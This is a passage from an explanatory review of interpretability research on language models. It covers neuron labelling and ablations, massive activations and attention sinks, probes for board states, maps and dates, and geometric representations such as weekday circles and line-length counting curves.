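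It is tempting to set the 90% beside the 1.7% of 2023, but almost everything about the two figures differs:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What counts as one unit | a neuron | one side of a neuron |
| Test | label predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | one main job, small related offshoots allowed |
| Tools | GPT-4 | AI systems of 2026 |

The 2026 count scores each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, so a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side adds two successes. If the two sides were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and many of those would still have two jobs in all.

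Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with the newer tools, which allows a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a more lenient criterion, not from cleaner neurons in newer models. We can't tell from these figures how much of the rise is due to the tools and how much to the criterion.

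Neel Nanda leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind and was the first author of the study of addition modulo 113. IBTimes UK reports that he found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its criterion for a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The distinction matters for the "do it yourself" neuron. Its history may explain how its meanings came together, but someone who sees it fire still has to work out which meaning is present.

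In Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they haven't missed something. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata partly answers this in the essay by comparing interpretability to a jigsaw, in which each piece that researchers understand limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. That may well help, but it remains a hope, since nobody has completed the jigsaw.

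### Later tests of the neuron view

Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues claim that neurons are sparse, possible to describe concisely, and predictable. Their approach partly addresses Nanda's complaint. They group the small circuits in which a neuron takes part into "modes", and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one, or several. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also test descriptions by prediction, for instance by simulating when the neuron will fire or by writing new inputs for it, and they compare neurons with random directions. The comparison with random directions matters most, because it can show whether the method would find tidy descriptions for anything at all.

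Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focus on what a neuron adds to the stream rather than what makes it fire. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem as odd a mix as those of the cat-and-car neuron, but it adds "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

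The words "at once" matter because a neuron could add "John" in one text and something unrelated in another, and still pass this test. The result is therefore about whether researchers can interpret a neuron in a given context, which is much easier than finding one meaning that covers every context. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

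Some of the disagreement over superposition may be about where it occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Simple counting supports the second point. Each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B writes its own vector to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if the neurons themselves have no superposition.

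There is also some evidence that neurons' roles overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features in transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with sparser units, are "neurons in disguise". But one of its case studies concerns a neuron that fires on the opening bracket before a citation. A second network, trained to imitate the one containing this neuron, had a neuron that fired on the same brackets but pushed the wrong way along the original neuron's output direction. Punctuation neurons, above all one for em dashes, pushed the right way, though none of them closely matched the original.

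### Removing a group of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes and examines an intervention from Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire's researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was still 0.91.

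The comparison with random neurons shows that not all damage of this size has the same effect, but it doesn't show that the 18 neurons carry information about the film. Yavuz demonstrates the difference in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with questions about capital cities. When he set 12 influential neurons to zero, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions also had little effect, because their activations hardly varied from question to question. Setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant value that the model relied on, rather than information about a specific capital such as Paris.

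Yavuz then built riddles like the one about *The Lion King* and copied activations from a simpler question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into 12 chosen neurons. In three small models, the answer began with the intermediate step, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Here the neurons did depend on the riddle and had little effect on other riddles. The full group was rarely necessary, though. For the *Lion King* riddle, four neurons were enough in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two groups with no neurons in common could each reverse it. A label such as "the Lion King neurons" may name only one of several sufficient groups. These models are much smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

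### Activations in the thousands

The most extreme constants that a model relies on can be seen without any labels. A typical activation in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B has a magnitude of about 0.2, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few in the hundreds or thousands, the largest about 2,600. They occur in only two of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in an early layer, keep nearly the same value through most of the network, and vanish close to the end. The paper found similar values in many other models.

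When the researchers set four of these numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model stopped working. Setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The researchers also saw no damage when they set the four extreme values to their averages over many texts, so the exact values carry almost no information about the text. They act as a fixed bias that nobody designed into the model.

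In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced such activations to individual weights. In the original Llama 7B, which has nearly seven billion weights, a single weight in the MLP of an early layer multiplies an already large neuron activation and produces the huge value in the residual stream. When the researchers set this weight to zero, the model could no longer produce sensible text and put far more probability on words such as "the". Each model they examined had at most six of these "super weights".

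The table gives the results of both studies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The accuracies are averages over multiple-choice and similar tests, and the two studies used different sets of tests.

| Model and change | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
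| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 69% |
| Four massive activations set to zero | too large to represent | 37% |
| The same four set to their averages | 5.47 | 69% |
| Llama 7B, unchanged | 5.67 | 70% |
| One super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69% |

Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight and put the huge activation back by hand. Accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must matter in other ways.

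### Why models attend to the first token

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks. In many language models, a large share of the attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They ran Llama 2 13B on long texts and let it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose to over 5,000 once the first tokens dropped out of this window, but it was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

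The usual explanation is that softmax forces each head's weights to add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head copies information from an earlier mention of a name, but the previous 1,000 tokens contain no such mention. If every token gets a match score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant vectors to the stream. If the first token gets a score of 12 and the rest stay at 0, the first token gets 99.4% of the weight. The head then adds almost nothing, as long as that token's value vector is close to zero. The massive activation makes the first token easy to recognise, so heads can give it a high score in any text.

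Several experiments fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appear to switch off particular heads by making them attend more to the first token. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value to attend to, and no massive activations formed. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose weights don't have to add up to one, and found no attention sinks.

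In *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why models would need so many inactive heads. Every head that averages over many positions makes the vectors at those positions more alike, and over dozens of layers the differences could disappear. Sinks limit this mixing. If this explanation is right, larger models and longer texts should require more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, about 46% of heads in the 8B model attended mainly to the first token, compared with 78% in the 405B model. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on longer stretches of text also developed stronger sinks.

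They tested the mixing more directly in Gemma 7B, a Google model, by changing one word of a prompt and measuring how far the effect spread to other positions. The effect spread farther when they removed the special token that normally opens every text. This result is suggestive, but the test has the same weakness as setting a constant to zero. Gemma was always trained with that token, so removing it may disrupt more than the sinks.

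Newer architectures give attention heads other ways to add little to the output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group, multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, the largest activations fell from about 1,050 to about 90, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they gated the value vectors instead, the largest activations shrank almost as much, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. So attention sinks can exist without massive activations. Alibaba adopted the output gate in its Qwen3-Next models.

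OpenAI used a different method in gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Each head has a learned constant that softmax includes as an extra score, alongside the scores for the tokens, but that corresponds to no token. In the example of the missing name, the constant can receive the 99.4%, so the weights on the actual tokens add up to only 0.6%.

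## Probes that read a board, a map or a date from hidden activations

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples to predict one property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's whole activation vector. A probe can therefore detect a property that the model spreads over many neurons, which a researcher who labels neurons one at a time will miss.

### How researchers train and score a probe

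The simplest probe is linear. For an activation x it computes

p = softmax(Wx)

Each row of W is a direction that represents one possible answer, and the probe scores each answer by the dot product of its row with x. Training changes only W, not the language model. Researchers evaluate the probe by its accuracy on activations held out from training.

To predict a number, such as a year, researchers often use ridge regression. The rows of a matrix A are the activations for many items, Y holds the true values, and the probe's predictions are AW. Training picks the W that minimises

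‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, to keep the probe from fitting noise in its training data. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if the probe always guesses the average.

A high score can mislead because the probe itself learns. If the activations merely identify the word, a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, "run" is usually a verb, and so on. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. If "dog" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call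 the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could learn almost any set of tags. A model's layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity.

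*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the control task's random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how short a description of the labels they allow, which reduces the need for a separate control task.

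A control also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen.

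### A board learned from lists of moves

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. The best-known attempt to go further uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

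Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, with nothing to indicate that there was a board, which squares were neighbours, or that discs had colours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version without the games that open with C5, about a quarter of the possible games. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

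Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer but about 25% on the untrained network, so they were not computing the board from the moves by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

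In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the problem was the labels. When they labelled each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"), a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black and white.

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let s be 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when s and t are equal. If the network stores s and t along two directions, a linear probe can compute only

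as + bt + c

The result must be positive when s and t are both 1 and when they are both −1. These two results add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The result must be negative in the two cases where s and t differ, but those results also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. On average about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised those and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 75% of the time.

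### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network used its board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal move it included and every legal one it missed. Nanda and colleagues did the same with a single addition at each layer:

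x′ = x + αd

Here d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change.

| Intervention | Errors per position without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, positions no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
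| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions are the most convincing part of this evidence, because the network can't have stored the right moves for boards that never occur. The interventions also confirm that later parts of the network respond to the directions from the linear probes.

Attention heads in the first layer copy information about occupied squares to later positions in the move list. A linear probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time, before any MLP has run. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network computes "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

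But the board does not explain all of the network's predictions. If the network always computed the board and then used it to find the legal moves, the complete board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were decodable first, even when they required only 90% of the board or only the squares needed to make the moves legal. They suggest that late in the game the network may use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Such a rule might check whether a square is empty and whether it is on the border or surrounded by the current player's discs. Changing the encoded board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use these rules alongside the board.

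Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without supervision, and very similar board features across models. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. Their results make it unlikely that the finding is peculiar to one network, but high accuracy doesn't show how much each model relies on its representation of the board.

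### Places and dates in Llama 2

Language models trained on ordinary text also contain something like a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" and trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when New York Times headlines were published.

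| What the probe predicts | Items | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little or no better than linear ones. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reexamines the release dates and American places in the 7B model, but looks for curves and surfaces instead of straight lines.

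A probe could score highly even if the model had no map. Suppose the model only had one direction for each country. The probe could learn to match each direction to that country's coordinates, which would put every city at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark left entire countries out of the training data for a probe that predicts places' locations from a model's activations. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe generally put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this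 weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into ours. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of features for larger regions could give the same result.

They also looked for signs that the model uses this information. In the 7B model, they found a neuron whose activity tracked release dates. Fixing its activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted when completing sentences such as "... was written in 19". Setting a location-sensitive neuron to zero worsened predictions most in sentences such as those about the oldest cities in "Europe". For another such neuron, the worst-affected predictions were mostly codes for tropical climates. These neurons therefore affect the model's predictions, but a neuron can help the model predict "Europe" without the model using a distance or a coordinate.

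Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered the rough relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together, so finding a map in text is less surprising than it may seem. Those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities, and their correlations were fairly weak.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Researchers can also use theory to predict a structure before they look for it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models, which move between states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

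One of their simplest examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a new random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. The first token is then the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, or a random 0 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the observer sees a 0, the fixed 0 is twice as likely as the random one, so their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If the next token is 1, the observer knows that the first was the fixed 0 and that a random bit comes next.

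In general, if bᵢ is the observer's probability for state i, then after token x the probability for state j becomes

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ P(x, j | i) / Σᵢₖ bᵢ P(x, k | i)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process emits x and moves from i to j. With three hidden states, the observer's belief is three numbers that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

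Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the 64 numbers in a trained network's final residual stream, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. Regression might be able to produce almost any shape from 64 dimensions, so they kept the same set of points but shuffled which string each belonged to. The predictions then all fell near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest.

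The network's beliefs contain more information than predicting the next token requires. In the example above, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start and after "01", but after "01" the token after next is certain to be 0. Shai and colleagues tested a process with many such cases, in which two random bits precede a third that shows whether they differ. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This structure was spread across layers, and the final layer alone did not contain it.

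The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs in the way the formula describes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the network builds the Mess3 fractal. Attention adds up one vector per token, with less weight on distant tokens, and produces a fractal with a different shape from the one the theory predicts. The predicted fractal appears only in the final output.

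### A street map with impossible streets

A probe can decode a location from a model's activations even when the model's map is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of directions, such as "east, north", and trained transformers to predict the next one. The underlying map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models nearly always predicted possible turns and usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

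Valid next steps are weaker evidence than they seem that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board's state, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

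They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner, the model should allow the same onward journeys from both. If they lead to different corners, it should identify journeys possible from only one of them. The taxi models did poorly. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. With these tests, the researchers also found incoherent models of Othello and logic puzzles.

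Perfect recovery of a map is a harsh standard, since a taxi driver who believed in one nonexistent alley would fail it. But the errors did affect the models' route-finding, which broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

### Orbits without Newton

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines what a model learns easily after its original training. The researchers fine-tune the model on a small new dataset whose answers depend only on the state of the supposed world, then test how it extends those answers to new cases. For Othello, they give each board a random label, 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to different boards.

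The main test used simulated planets. A transformer predicted their paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor. The formulas they fitted to those predictions were nonsensical laws of gravity that changed with the data they used. In Othello, the models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by where the pieces were.

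The network may still have learned something general about orbits. Kepler could predict planetary paths from their geometry without knowing about forces, and the simulation left out the pull of one planet on another, so the network didn't need to represent gravity to do the original task. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the same failure, which persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and argues that assumptions built into a transformer help determine whether it learns a Kepler-like or a Newton-like model.

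The Othello results conflict less than they seem to. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes which moves it predicts as legal, so the network uses the board for that task, but it may not use it for anything else. If two boards allow the same moves, the original training does little to keep them distinct in the last layers, and training on a new task may then build on the legal moves instead of the board.

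### Testing whether a model uses its map

To show that Llama 2 uses a map, researchers would need to change a place's location in the model's activations and check all the answers that depend on it. They could shift the activation for Paris along the probe's longitude direction until the probe placed it near Tokyo, then ask the model for Paris's time zone, distance from London and nearest sea. If all the answers changed to fit the new position, and this also worked for mid-ocean positions where no city exists, the model would be computing with locations. If the model only started to call Paris a Japanese city, the direction might merely help it recall a country. Shifting the activation by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the change any disturbance would cause.

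The taxi study suggests also checking whether different descriptions of the same place lead to the same answers. "The capital of France" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower" should give the same distance to London, and moving Paris on the model's internal map should change both answers by the same amount. Othello-GPT has passed the equivalent of the first test for legal moves, including on impossible boards. The evidence for Llama 2's map consists of accurate probes and a few influential neurons, and the belief-state study included no interventions.

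## Fitting a geometric shape to activations and putting it back

Researchers can compute an activation from a property, the reverse of what a probe does. They guess a formula for how a model stores, say, the day of the week, and fit the formula's constants to real activations. Then they replace the real activation with the formula's output during a run and check whether the model still works. Nanda and colleagues did this with the neurons of their addition network.

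Replacing activations with values from the fitted formula tests more than a probe does, because a probe can succeed with information that the model never uses. To pass, the formula has to supply what the later layers need in a form they can use.

But more than one formula can pass this test. If researchers test only seven points, one for each day of the week, a circle through those points does exactly as well as a heptagon with its corners there. A flexible formula can also reproduce the shape of a simpler one. So a good result shows that the formula is adequate for the inputs tested, but not whether another would have done as well.

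### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months around another. The researchers tested whether models use these circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

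| Model | Day questions answered correctly | Month questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, so a model can have the circles and still be unable to do the sums.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues used the obvious formula. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day d lies at

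(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The formula places the days on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to this circle. They then ran the map backwards to turn Thursday's point into an activation, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. Thursday's position in the new activation therefore came from the formula, not from a prompt about Thursday. If the model uses the circle, replacing Monday's activation with this one should change its answer to "Two days from Monday is" from "Wednesday" to "Saturday".

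In the early layers, inserting the formula's output shifted the scores from the old answer to the new one almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a real Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle.

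These interventions show that the circle is sufficient to specify the starting day. They don't show that it is necessary, because the averaging also removed any other record of the day that the model might normally use. Nor do they show that the model adds by rotating the point around the circle, since it could convert Thursday's point into a number and do the addition some other way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle for the computation.

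The circles qualify the idea that every feature is a single direction. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, though the days are adjacent. Engels and colleagues count features as separate only if they vary independently, as they suggest latitude and longitude might, or never occur together. The cosine and sine of the weekday circle don't meet this standard, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. They therefore treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature, and propose that an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features, only some of which are lines.

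The circle still lies in a flat plane, so linear probes and simple additions work on it. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, but their method may have missed some. Other researchers have since fitted a helix to how language models store numbers.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the words "very late on" moved Mistral's activation for a weekday slightly towards the next day, and "very early on" moved it towards the previous one. This suggested that points between two days on the circle represent times between those days.

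Gupta and colleagues tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an early-layer activation along it in equal steps. The model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother when they did the same in a late layer, but activations there feed almost directly into the output scores.

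Neither clock times nor uncertainty filled the 44 to 60 degree gaps between neighbouring days on the ring. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as far as phrases with no connection to time, such as "notably dusty". In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. A change of the same size outside the ring's plane, along the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days.

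The interventions by Engels and colleagues that changed the models' answers used the points for actual days and months, so this result doesn't undermine them. Researchers seem to add the arcs between the points when they draw the curve. Weekdays may be a special case, since their names don't blend into one another. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work. They also say it isn't yet certain that the model normally uses a region where small changes have little effect.

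### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break such lines. Its input is a list of tokens that doesn't show how many characters each contains. Even so, when the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

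In one prompt, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model starts a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. A linear probe can predict the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985) even though the curve isn't straight, just as height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase.

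The curve avoids problems that two simpler designs would have:

- On a single line, neighbouring counts need some minimum distance between them, or noise will blur them together. If that distance is 1, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such a range badly, partly because they rescale the residual stream before each part uses it.
- With a separate perpendicular direction for each count, the model would need 150 dimensions. The vectors for 42 and 43 would also be no more alike than those for 42 and 142, so a slight miscount would do as much damage as a large one.

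All the vectors on the curve have similar lengths, and nearby counts have similar but distinguishable vectors. The drawback is some interference, with the similarity between two vectors falling below zero and then rising again as their counts move further apart.

A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are circles on which each character adds an angle w. If a head rotates the count i forward by d characters and takes the dot product with the width k, the result is

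cos(w(i + d − k))

The dot product is largest when exactly d characters remain. With d = 8, it peaks at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 72 on an 80-character line, so the same rotation works for every width. If the model stored the character count and line width along straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to their product, so it would keep growing as the line of text filled up instead of peaking near the end.

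The model uses several of these heads with different rotations, because one alone gives similar output with 5 and with 17 characters left. Their combined output separates all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

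To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 characters from the "aluminum" prompt and added the average for a different count. Making this swap in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break.

These experiments show that the six dimensions matter, but they test the curve's shape less directly than the weekday experiment tested the circle, because the researchers put back averages of real activations rather than values computed from a formula. The evidence for the rotation comes mostly from the heads' weights, which line up each count with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer did not line them up this way.

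T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. GPT-2 XL predicted only 20% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, so size alone did not determine performance. In Llama 3.1 8B the curve made one full turn over about 155 positions, but every line in the test was 150 characters wide, so the turn may reflect the range of counts in the data rather than how the model counts. T-Tech ran no interventions to test this.

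### Words bound to roles

A day or a character count is a single quantity, whereas a sentence also has structure. If a model stored "The spy helped the poet" by adding up one vector per word, it would store "The poet helped the spy" in exactly the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks avoid this by multiplying the vector for each word by a vector for its role, such as subject or object. Their formula for an activation h is

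h = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. W converts the sum of these grids into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant. Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the paper, introduced such tensor product representations in the 1980s as a way for neural networks to encode symbols.

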